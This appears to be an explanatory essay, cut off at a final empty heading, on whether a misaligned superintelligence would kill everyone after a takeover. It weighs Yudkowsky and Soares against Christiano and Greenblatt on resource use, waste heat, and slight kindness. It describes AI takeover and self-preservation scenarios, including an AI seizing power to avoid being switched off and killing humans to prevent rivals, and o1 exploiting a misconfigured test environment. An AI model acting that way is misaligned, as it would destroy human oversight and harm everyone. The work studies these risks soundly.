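# Would misaligned superintelligence kill everyone? The case for extinction and the other possible outcomes

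## What "everyone dies" claims, and what else could happen

Some AI researchers expect that an AI system far more capable than people would kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. Others agree that such a system could seize power but expect many people, perhaps most, to survive. The best-known statement of the first view is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for over two decades.

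Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", and with roughly today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say they are not exaggerating.

The claim is about superintelligence, which does not exist yet, built with present methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay written independently of the book, accepts that a safe way to build such systems probably exists in principle, but treats it as a long-term hope. The claim gives no date, and it is less certain than the book's title suggests. A page on the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save the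 friend, who would then be paralysed from the neck down. The authors accept that survival is possible, but they think it very unlikely and, in most versions, still a catastrophe.

The claim was back in the news a year after publication. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned and wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, not fake, and he objected to private companies making this decision alone.

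Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post that CBS News reproduced, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) added that the figure was Hubinger's and not the company's, and that he considered the risk from currently available models low. About a week later, Soares made clear that he meant the title literally. In a CNN story that Scripps News carried, he said the most likely outcome was "the last human drawing the last breath."

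Sceptics answered quickly. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, dismissed the arguments as science fiction in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove. Khlaaf objected mainly to the missing details of how the killing would happen, which Coxon admitted were "very difficult to convey". But the objection applies to the outcome too. Nobody can check a prediction that everyone dies without first deciding what counts as dying, and the people who take the prediction most seriously have not decided that.

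### The terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system, or group of systems, far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, surpassed every human player after three days of training. A superintelligence would have a similar lead over humans in science, business and war.

AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed it. It had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended, and nothing in its earlier behaviour had revealed the difference.

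An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AI gains effectively all power over what happens on Earth without humans having agreed to it. For example, the systems running the factories, power grids and armies might stop taking orders, with nobody able to make them obey. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines the term more precisely. Greenblatt excludes a coup by a general with obedient AI, because a human group controls the AI. The definition also excludes deals in which AI buys its power from humans and largely keeps its side of the bargain, and futures in which digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of power. Because these exclusions remove some of the gentler ways of losing control, the death toll "given takeover" should be higher under Greenblatt's definition than under a looser one.

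*Extinction* means that every human being is dead. A plague that killed 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because 83 million people would survive.

*Permanent disempowerment* means that humans survive but can never regain control of their future, or of more than a tiny share of resources. For example, a healthy population might live on one protected continent while AI uses everything else in the solar system, and no vote or revolt could change this.

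An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The protected continent qualifies, even if nobody died on the way there. It follows that a person can call AI an existential risk without predicting a single death, and a reader who takes "existential" to mean "lethal" will misread a good deal of what researchers write. (A minority, sometimes called successionists, would not regard even extinction as a loss if the AI that replaced humanity were a worthy successor.)

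### Three links

*IABIED Book Review*, written for readers of the online forum LessWrong, divides the book's thesis into four claims: general intelligence is extremely powerful, superintelligence is possible and probably near, aligning it is extremely difficult, and a misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction, which would be bad. To consider who survives, we can reduce the argument to three steps: someone builds a superintelligence, it is misaligned and takes over, and everyone then dies.

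In probabilities, the chance of extinction by this route is a product:

P(everyone dies) = P(built) × P(takeover, if built) × P(everyone dies, if takeover)

Yudkowsky and Soares assume the first link holds and say the other two follow with very high probability. Hubinger's figure covers the whole chain and has a ten-year limit. It may also cover other routes, such as people using AI to make weapons, since the post referred only to AI killing all humans. The two statements are therefore compatible, and we can learn very little about the last link from a headline figure. Suppose, for illustration, that two people both put extinction within ten years at 10%. One might give 25% to superintelligence arriving in that time, 40% to a takeover if it does, and 100% to everyone dying after a takeover. The other might give 50%, 50% and 40%, and so think humanity would more likely than not survive a takeover.

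This section takes the first two links as given and examines the third, which has had less scrutiny than the others. The reviewer on LessWrong assumes it, having seen no good counterargument and doubting that one exists, and spends the review on whether alignment is hard. Greenblatt finds a takeover quite conceivable, but he thinks there are strong counterarguments to the third link and calls it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* bases the link mainly on the claims that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem an AI might have, and that AI is unlikely to care about humans even a little.

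Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about what AI would do in pursuit of its own goals, whoever built it. Deliberate killing by people using AI is a separate issue. Much of the press coverage in September 2026 conflated the two, and the Los Angeles Times noted that many AI researchers worry most about nations or groups turning AI on their enemies.

### The possible outcomes

If the third link fails, several quite different futures are possible. The table includes shared power for contrast, since it is at most a borderline case of takeover.

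| Outcome | What happens to people | Is it extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human being is dead. | Yes |
| A small remnant | Most people die, during the takeover or after it, and some survive. | No |
| A confined population | Humans live on in a shelter, a reserve or a kind of zoo. | No |
| Comfortable life without control | People live well, possibly better than now, on a tiny share of resources and with no say over the rest. | No |
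| Uploads | Bodies die, and working digital copies of people's brains run on computers. | Disputed |
| Humans altered against their will | Bodies live, but AI changes minds so deeply that the earlier person may be gone. | Disputed |
| Fates worse than death | AI keeps people alive in conditions they would give up their lives to escape. | No |
| Shared power | Humans or their digital descendants keep a real share of control, by bargain or by strength. | No |

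A single takeover could combine several rows. It might kill most people, confine some of the rest and upload others. Every row except the last is an existential catastrophe as defined above, which is one reason Soares has put little effort into telling them apart. In the discussion under Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on why an indifferent AI would destroy humanity, he says he does not confidently rule out a small future for humans on a spare asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star of their own. He is concerned about the loss of everything else. But the difference between the first row and the fourth is enormous to someone asking whether their children will be alive.

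### Who counts as dead

For the two disputed rows the answer depends on a choice about words, and the main participants choose differently.

Greenblatt uses consent to decide whether a person whom an AI has digitised counts as dead. The person has died if they would object, on reflection, to the copying or to what happens to the copy afterwards. They have survived if they agreed to it or would be content with it on reflection. The same test applies to changes to a living brain, so an AI that rewired all of humanity to approve of it would have killed everyone, even though their bodies were still alive. Compared with counting destroyed bodies, this rule can raise or lower the death toll.

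Soares is stricter about what counts as survival. He thinks it moderately likely that a misaligned AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects such an AI to build a facsimile of humanity optimised for its own tastes, and he counts that as killing us, so by his standard everyone could be dead even if the planet were full of cheerful, human-looking beings. He compares the AI to people who set out to preserve nature but then rework it to end the suffering of wild animals, so that what they keep only resembles the original.

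Soares and Greenblatt mostly agree about facsimiles. Greenblatt also doesn't count newly made human-like beings as human survival unless they really descend from people now living. They disagree about stored minds. Suppose an AI scans every brain, consumes the bodies for material, and later sells the scans to aliens who revive the people in pleasant surroundings. Soares finds this plausible but classes it with "exotic afterlives", and remarks that people who believe in heaven still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding a caveat. Under Greenblatt's rule, the revived people never died if they were content with the outcome on reflection.

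Whether an outcome counts as extinction also depends on the time limit. Greenblatt counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. If an AI harmed nobody but prevented all further births, the last person would die of old age about a century later. Greenblatt would count that as extinction unless humans had made an informed choice to stop having children. Hubinger's ten-year limit would exclude it. One commenter under Soares's post, estimating how many people an AI would kill, also explicitly excludes cases where it lets everyone live a normal lifespan and then allows civilisation to end. Under Greenblatt's rule, a population that an AI protected for four centuries and then discarded would count as having survived.

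Estimates also differ in how many deaths they cover. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes Soares's confidence in the same discussion, estimates the chance of "billions of deaths". The commenter gives separate figures for the death of more than 99% of people and for the death of literally everyone. Comparing these numbers with the book's title mixes up different outcomes, and this tends to make the case for extinction look stronger than it is, because billions of people can die while billions survive.

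Soares and Greenblatt would disagree less if they agreed on terms, but they would still disagree. Soares accepts that he should not say humanity will die if he means that it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology. He says "die" because he thinks such confinement is improbable. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at only about one in four. He counts willing uploads as survivors, so we can't tell from that estimate exactly how many people he expects to keep their bodies, but he plainly expects more people to keep them than Soares does.

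## The argument that an indifferent AI would kill us for resources

Soares and Greenblatt disagree about how many people would survive an AI takeover, but both expect that everyone would die if the AI held all power, gave human survival no weight, and had no outside incentive to keep people alive. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about you at all and put the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

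Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The AI is indifferent. It gives human survival no weight, for or against.
2. More matter and energy would help it achieve its goals.
3. Humans live on matter and energy that it could use, and their bodies consist of more.
4. So it uses them, and people die.

The argument does not require the AI to hate anyone. Its second premise is an old one. Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems would have a drive to acquire resources and use them efficiently. An AI with the goal of proving theorems, for example, can prove more of them with more computers, which need metal and power.

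Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could take both the asteroids and the Earth, so the only question is whether harvesting Earth would yield more than it uses up. He is answering the many people who say that Earth is tiny and an AI could mine the asteroids and leave us alone.

### How people would die

Soares's post emphasises sunlight and living matter as resources an AI would take. Christiano replies that fast industrial expansion could wreck the climate as a by-product, and he thinks this more mundane way for an AI to kill people is both more likely and more important.

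Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. A planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to be warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is Earth's current average surface temperature (288 K, or 15°C), S is the strength of the sunlight arriving at Earth (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the fraction of it that Earth reflects (0.3), and Q is the waste heat from machines per square metre of the planet's surface. Q is now about 0.04 watts, which causes almost no warming. Balbi and Lingam take three danger levels from biology and climate science, and solving the formula for Q shows how much energy use would have to grow to reach each one.

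| Warming | Likely effect | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | About 500 times | 9 |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for humans and other placental mammals | About 1,000 times | 10 |
| 42°C | The planet may lose much of its liquid water | About 4,300 times | 12 |

These figures leave out greenhouse gases, which would add to the warming. They also apply only to energy from fuel, such as uranium or the hydrogen in seawater. Solar power on the ground adds less heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of that light anyway. By the same formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would still warm it by about 27°C, and no crops could grow under them.

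*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, found that physical output could double roughly every year using only 2017 production methods. Growth would start more slowly, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled yearly, Earth would pass the 6°C mark after about 13 years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) assumes much slower growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand, and still has the surface at 100°C in 67 years. I would not put weight on either date, since both extend a growth rate far beyond anything on record.

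 The sturdier finding is that the limit lies only about a dozen doublings away.

Warming of 6°C or 12°C could kill billions of people without causing extinction, because some would survive near the poles, in the mountains or in cooled buildings. Warming would kill everyone only if the AI kept heating the planet beyond that point. An indifferent AI would not stop to spare us, but it might stop and move its industry into space because computers also work badly in heat.

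An AI that moved to space and left Earth untouched could still kill us by cutting off our sunlight. Earth would freeze if the AI, wanting the Sun's whole output, surrounded it with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, or took the Sun apart.

The AI could also burn the biosphere for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not redone for years, that the living matter on a square metre of Earth holds about as much energy as that square metre receives from the sun in ten days. The AI could collect this energy only once, but Soares thinks even that could be worthwhile, because a faster start would let the AI's probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error.

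Soares adds a reason to kill people that would hold even if Earth's resources were worthless. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real competitor. He expects killing people to be easier than monitoring them forever while they try to evade it. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with a human body, and Christiano thinks that far less than a trillionth of an advanced civilisation's resources would make humans almost harmless to it. Both replies show that guarding people would take few resources, but not why an indifferent AI would spend any on people who give it nothing in return. The threat of a rival matters most to an AI that has only just won, and it shrinks as the AI's lead grows.

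### The sunlight calculation

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky responds to "e/accs", people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Some of them had claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight an AI would give up if it built a Dyson sphere but left a gap so that daylight still reached Earth.

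The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, intercepts a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m / 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares asking for that share to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would never miss the money, but he doesn't send it to strangers who ask. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random until he had nothing left, he could make only about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are vastly more things than that to spend $77 on. He can afford any one of them, but whether he pays for it depends on whether he wants to.

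Keeping people alive could take much less energy than leaving the gap. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The true requirement would be higher, because this counts only what bodies burn and not the energy lost in growing food. Humanity now uses about 25 times as much energy in its machines and buildings. But the rough figure is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. He thinks the size of the solar system won't help people if developers can't make an AI that wants them to live. If developers could make one, it could keep people alive on a small fraction of Earth's sunlight, and the size of the solar system would hardly matter.

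### The price of sparing people

Leaving a gap in the sphere means giving up a share of one star's output. An AI with plans for billions of years would care more about how many galaxies it could reach, so for it the main drawback of sparing people would be delay.

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year, and that killing humans would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt also expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and he expects the AI would give up well under a billionth of its resources.

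A rough calculation supports them. A probe leaving now at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and the expansion of the universe shrinks that radius by about one light year every year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so a year's delay loses 3 / 16.5 billion of the reachable volume, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion.

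Of the ways to keep humans alive that Greenblatt considers, preserving Earth would use the most resources, though he still puts it below a billionth of what the AI would have. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would use less. Uploads might use about a trillionth, or even less. An AI that barely cared about human survival might therefore choose the option that uses the fewest resources and destroy everything else.

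None of this refutes the argument about an indifferent AI. Let *w* be the share of its resources that an AI would give up to keep humans alive, and *c* the share it would have to give up to do so. The AI spares people if *w* is greater than *c*. If *w* is zero, people die even if *c* is only a trillionth. But if *w* is one millionth and *c* is one billionth, the AI spares them, because it would give up a thousand times more than it has to. Similarly, a slight wish to see humans dead would be enough for the AI to kill them.

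Christiano calls this the crux and complains that Soares's post does not address it. For scale, he estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Soares replied that he meant only to explain what an utterly indifferent AI would do, and that the case for expecting death also needs the claim that AI is unlikely to care about us at all. The two disagree less than their tone suggests, because the resource argument is sound if *w* is exactly zero, but we can conclude very little from it if *w* is one millionth.

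Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motive would fail to save people at around 20%, for three reasons. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it values. It might never get round to such a minor priority, just as human organisations rarely get round to theirs. Or several AIs might be racing one another for resources and unable to agree on a truce.

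An AI loses far more by delaying its growth to spare people if it is racing a rival. If industry doubles every year, an AI that pauses for a month ends up about 6% smaller than a rival that doesn't, whereas a lone AI that pauses for a month loses one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, the AI would still lose very little by sparing people, so his conclusion that it would kill us depends even more on it being completely indifferent to us.

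### Would an AI want that much?

The argument also assumes that some AI would keep seeking more resources. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it requires at least one superintelligence to go "hard enough to eat all the sunlight", rather than every one of them stopping at a few gigawatts.

His simplest reason is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. AI companies want systems that cure cancer, and an AI that gives up easily won't do that.

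Training for hard problems also rewards persistence. Yudkowsky's example is o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. In one hacking test, o1 had to break into a server and retrieve hidden text, but a bug had prevented the server from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky sees the same persistence in the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn but has no feelings about them.

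These examples are better evidence that AI systems pursue goals persistently than that they seek ever more resources. A chess game ends at checkmate, and o1's task ended when it had the text. A system can work very hard towards a goal that takes only modest resources to achieve.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a separate argument for unlimited appetite in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on their book's website. People don't stockpile ever more oxygen, but they would probably keep accepting easy chances to make the world better. If an AI has hundreds of desires and even one has no limit, its overall appetite has no limit. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could use extra energy to make sure that it was red and to defend it from anyone who might repaint it.

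This is plausible, but the extra resources may be worth very little to such an AI. They might only raise its confidence that the car is red from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. A wholly indifferent AI would still take that gain, so limited goals don't protect people from it. But if an AI with limited goals cared about humans even slightly, it would give up the last planet, because it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

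The usual technical proposal for making an AI lazy instead is a "satisficer", which accepts any plan that is good enough rather than looking for the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares object in *Can we just make it lazy?* that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to do its job, since that plan is also good enough. This shows that a satisficer could choose such a plan, not that it would. But a satisficer makes a great many decisions, and choosing such a plan once would be enough to create the hard-working AI.

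Developers could also penalise an AI in training for doing more than a task required. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would be a superficial fix that wouldn't last as the AI grew more capable and modified itself. They argue that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than "push a little, and build nothing that pushes harder". They base this judgement on past theoretical work, and nobody has been able to test it on a superintelligence.

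Other researchers take more seriously the possibility that an AI's wants would be limited. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy some of an AI's unintended wishes, where doing so is safe and takes few resources, so that the AI has less reason to work against them. This might make a takeover less likely, but it would do little for people after one, when the AI could satisfy its wishes without their help.

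Even an AI with modest goals could kill us. An AI that wanted only a few solar systems would still begin on Earth, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, and the easiest way to reach the others might be to strip ours for resources. Christiano suggests that an AI might want Earth in particular, perhaps as a giant data centre. Sparing us would then mean giving up a large part of everything it wanted, and a slight preference for human survival would not be enough to make it do that.

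An AI might also dislike rapid change and not want fast industrial expansion. Greenblatt allows for this but doesn't think it changes the odds much. If several AIs share power, only one has to want expansion for it to happen, unless the others reach an agreement with it or fight it. Binder similarly points out that if one country bans the robots, another can grow rich by allowing them.

If a single AI is in charge, the argument depends on how much that AI wants, rather than how much the greediest possible AI would want. Its victory is some evidence of ambition, since an AI content with a solar panel in the woods would not have tried to take over. But it might have seized power only to stop people from switching it off. Such an AI could have little use for Earth's resources, and its main reason to kill anyone would then be the other one Soares gives, that survivors might build a rival.

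## Whether a misaligned AI would care about humans a little

Keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of a misaligned AI's resources, so an AI willing to give up a millionth for that purpose could easily do it. Much therefore depends on whether a misaligned AI would care about humans slightly or not at all. Christiano and Soares argued about this at length in 2023, in the comments under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*. In that post Soares says that the wish for all kinds of beings to flourish is "written in our hearts" and not in the stars, so an AI would not automatically share it. Christiano did not dispute that, but he objected to the suggestion, which he finds throughout Soares's and Yudkowsky's writing, that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

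Christiano used "kindness" to mean an AI's willingness to spend at least a tiny share of its resources on what existing weaker beings want. Soares renamed this trait *pseudokindness* because the ordinary word suggests too much. An AI that left humanity one planet and took the rest of the galaxy would qualify. A pseudokind AI would only have to take some account of the humans who already exist, and would not need to think that a universe with humans is better than one without them.

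In the same thread, Christiano still estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

### The case for a trace of kindness

Christiano reasons from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures with no power to reward or punish them. He thinks people want cows to get what cows want, and don't merely enjoy seeing them in a field. People kill cows when it serves other goals, but not for arbitrarily small gains. Christiano considers it safe to say that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weaker beings exist. By his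 figures, a millionth is about $100 million a year, which is less than some animal charities spend.

He contrasts this with the view he attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares, that there is a 90% chance AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. Holding that view would mean being confident that AI will be at least a million times less kind than the only example available.

Christiano also argues from the messiness of minds. Human preferences are a jumble of many drives, and he expects an AI's to be a jumble too. The more separate drives a mind has, the more chances there are that one of them is kind. If it has *n* unrelated drives and each has a probability *p* of being the right sort of concern, then:

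P(at least one is kind) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has 1,000 unrelated drives, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of including the right sort of concern for humans, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If all 1,000 came from a single underlying goal and were kind or unkind together, the chance would be 0.1%. Having many unrelated drives helps a lot only if kindness isn't too rare in each, and a sceptic could argue that it is. If the chance per drive is one in a million, 1,000 unrelated drives still give only 0.1%.

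Christiano thinks training could make an AI care about humans a little. Developers train AI to imitate text by people, many of whom are kind, and then reward it for behaving in ways people like. Being kind to humans is a very good strategy for an AI trained this way. The pressures that made humans care about cows seem weaker, if anything. Christiano also sees almost nothing in training that would select against a trace of kindness, because it takes up so few resources.

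### Is human kindness a fluke?

Christiano makes much of his case by answering objections. One objection is that nobody could make an AI kind, because nobody knows how to align AI at all. He replies that nobody was trying to make humans kind either.

Another objection is that Christiano chose to ask about kindness because humans happen to be kind, and that any species might assume other minds share its quirks. Christiano agrees that it would be a mistake to argue that AI will like art because humans do. But he says any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI will be kind to them, whether or not they are kind themselves. He therefore thinks the human example is fair evidence.

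One example of a kind mind is weak evidence about whether 20% or 80% of minds are kind, but strong evidence against kindness being extremely rare. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only one mind in a million is kind, and thinks there is a 1% chance that half are. If they draw one mind at random and it is kind, they should become more than 99.9% sure that half of all minds are kind. The argument's weak point is the assumption of a random draw, because humans are at best a sample of evolved minds, and an AI comes from a different process.

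Yudkowsky's explanation of human kindness relies on that difference. As Christiano summarises it, humans became kind through about ten accidents. They had to trade favours, but were not clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship. They usually lived near their allies, so they benefited from being nice to whoever was around. They understood other people by imagining being them. Some came to believe in religions and in objective moral truths. Christiano takes Yudkowsky to give other evolved species perhaps a 5% chance of being nice, because they might have had a few similar accidents, and AI a chance close to zero, because it would have had none.

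Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten different things each made humans a bit kinder, there are many ways to become kind, and other minds probably have their own. Extreme totals are also less likely when many independent factors add up, just as the average of ten dice is rarely close to six, so humans are unlikely to be an extreme case.

This is a good answer if each factor makes kindness more likely on its own. If kindness needed several of them together, a longer list would make it rarer. Five independent requirements, each with a one-in-ten chance, would all be met once in 100,000 cases. Christiano sees no sign that human kindness needed such a combination. But an AI could lack all of these factors, since it has no tribe or kin, and the averaging argument can't rule that out. For AI, he has to rely on two other possible sources of kindness, imitation of humans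 and rewards for pleasing them.

He gives similar replies to people who explain kindness as a misfiring of parental love, or as a result of fitting the plan for a brain into a small genome. Humans can tell relatives from strangers, yet still care slightly about strangers. Machine learning is imprecise in its own ways, and he has seen no persuasive argument that its imprecision is less likely to produce kindness than evolution's. He is also not persuaded that kindness comes only from human culture, because people are kind to animals that take no part in that culture.

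The objection Christiano finds compelling is that AI developers keep training a system after it has become smart, whereas evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were still fairly stupid. A creature that can't work out when kindness would benefit it does better if it simply feels kind. Humans became good at such reasoning only recently, so evolution has had little time to remove the feelings that the reasoning made unnecessary. A smart AI could work out when to seem kind, and further training might gradually remove any real kindness.

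Christiano answers that training would remove an AI's kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training. He concedes that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability. The objection is therefore much stronger for an AI trained to win wars or crush business rivals than for one trained to help its users. Even without a penalty, later training might overwrite a trait that nothing rewarded. Christiano allows that arguments like these could lower the chance of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat lower, but he calls a figure near zero "a joke".

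### The many ways to care

Soares accepts part of this. If an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing weak beings in precisely the right way, he thinks there is a decent chance that people alive today would enjoy their future. But he thinks "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" could mean many things, most of them bad for us. For example, an AI that gave a baby everything it wanted might never let it grow up. The problem is milder for adults, but what they ask for often differs from what they choose, and both may differ from what they would want after long thought.

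The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that few of the ways an AI might care about humans would be the right kind. The page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* imagines an AI that grants any human wish within a small budget of energy and matter, with no guidance or safeguards, so humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for it. Another AI wants to preserve humans but edits them to suit its own taste. A third values all living things almost equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios to illustrate the range of possibilities, not as predictions, and they doubt that an AI would start down such a path at all.

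They argue that having some human values is different from having all of them at a low weight. An AI with all of them at a low weight might satisfy its stronger desires first and then give people a small but pleasant part of the universe. An AI with only some of them would combine those with its other desires and might produce something no human wanted. Even an AI with every human value except a love of novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

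It also wouldn't be enough for an AI to value something that humans provide. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the supplement, describes an AI that loves symmetry and finds human bodies beautifully symmetrical. It could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using as few resources as possible. People who wanted eggs and meat treated chickens similarly, packing them into factory farms and breeding some with breasts so heavy that they can't walk. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens. *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* says that an AI that valued us as historical relics might likewise keep our brains in amber. It predicts that superintelligence will kill us, "but only mostly".

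Soares also doubts that humans are pseudokind, which would leave Christiano without his one example. Soares might pay $5 to give every fish what it wanted, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings that understood friendship. Likewise, an AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for humans might prefer to spend them on improved humans rather than on existing ones.

Christiano replies that ordinary people don't help others like that. If they saw that some creatures hated the help on offer, they would try something else. He concedes that some utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total welfare, might press on, but he thinks they are unusual. He asks us to imagine a weaker species wondering whether it will survive the arrival of humans, who have no reason to kill its members, can talk to them and care about them a tiny bit. He thinks it would be strange for these creatures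 to conclude that human help was bound to be as bad as murder. To avoid that outcome, humans would only have to listen when the creatures objected, not work out what they would want after perfect reflection.

Soares answers that the creatures might not object. They might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He mentions that some teenagers with foolish philosophies would commit to them permanently if they could.

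That is a real danger, though more of a ruined future than of extinction. The careless wish and the nematode paradise leave everyone dead, but a humanity that agreed to change itself step by step into something strange would still be alive, at least by Greenblatt's test of informed consent. Soares said the exchange was shifting him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them, though he wasn't sure where he would end up.

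The simplest form of caring might be to leave people alone. One commenter asked Soares why somebody who feared getting an alien's wishes wrong would not just do that. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, suggested under *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI trained on human culture might well acquire a respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those that did. It would not need a theory of what is good for us, and it would avoid the meddling involved in most of the supplement's bad endings. Leaving people alone would still require it to limit the heat from its own industry and let sunlight through for as long as they lived, so it would have to regard a habitable planet as belonging to them.

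### How small is the target?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts disputes the idea that small errors ruin values. Grace compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, and a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from many photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person listing human values might leave out the love of novelty. A system that learns values from many examples would probably make many tiny errors instead, and Grace can't think of a tiny error that would be disastrous.

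The comparison with an image generator supports the claim that AI can learn what humans value more than the claim that AI would act on those values. Drawing faces is all the image generator has to do, but an AI could understand human values perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict or manipulate people. Grace recognises this problem and says that an AI that merely pretended to share our values might have almost any goal.

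An AI that had learned our values as well as image generators learn faces would probably not have seized power against everyone's wishes, so an AI that did seize power probably learned them less well. One reader of the Redwood Research notes thinks that any training good enough to leave genuine concern for humans would have prevented the takeover. Soares believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

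That follows only if the hard part is giving the AI the right kind of concern. Alignment also requires the concern to be strong enough to outweigh whatever else the AI wants. An AI with a correct but weak concern for people might still take over because it wanted something else a million times more. In a reply to another reader, Greenblatt says he thinks developers are reasonably likely to produce this kind of weak concern even if they do only as much alignment work as makes commercial sense. A takeover would be strong evidence that any concern the AI had was too weak to prevent it, but weaker evidence that the AI had no concern at all.

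### Would the kindness last?

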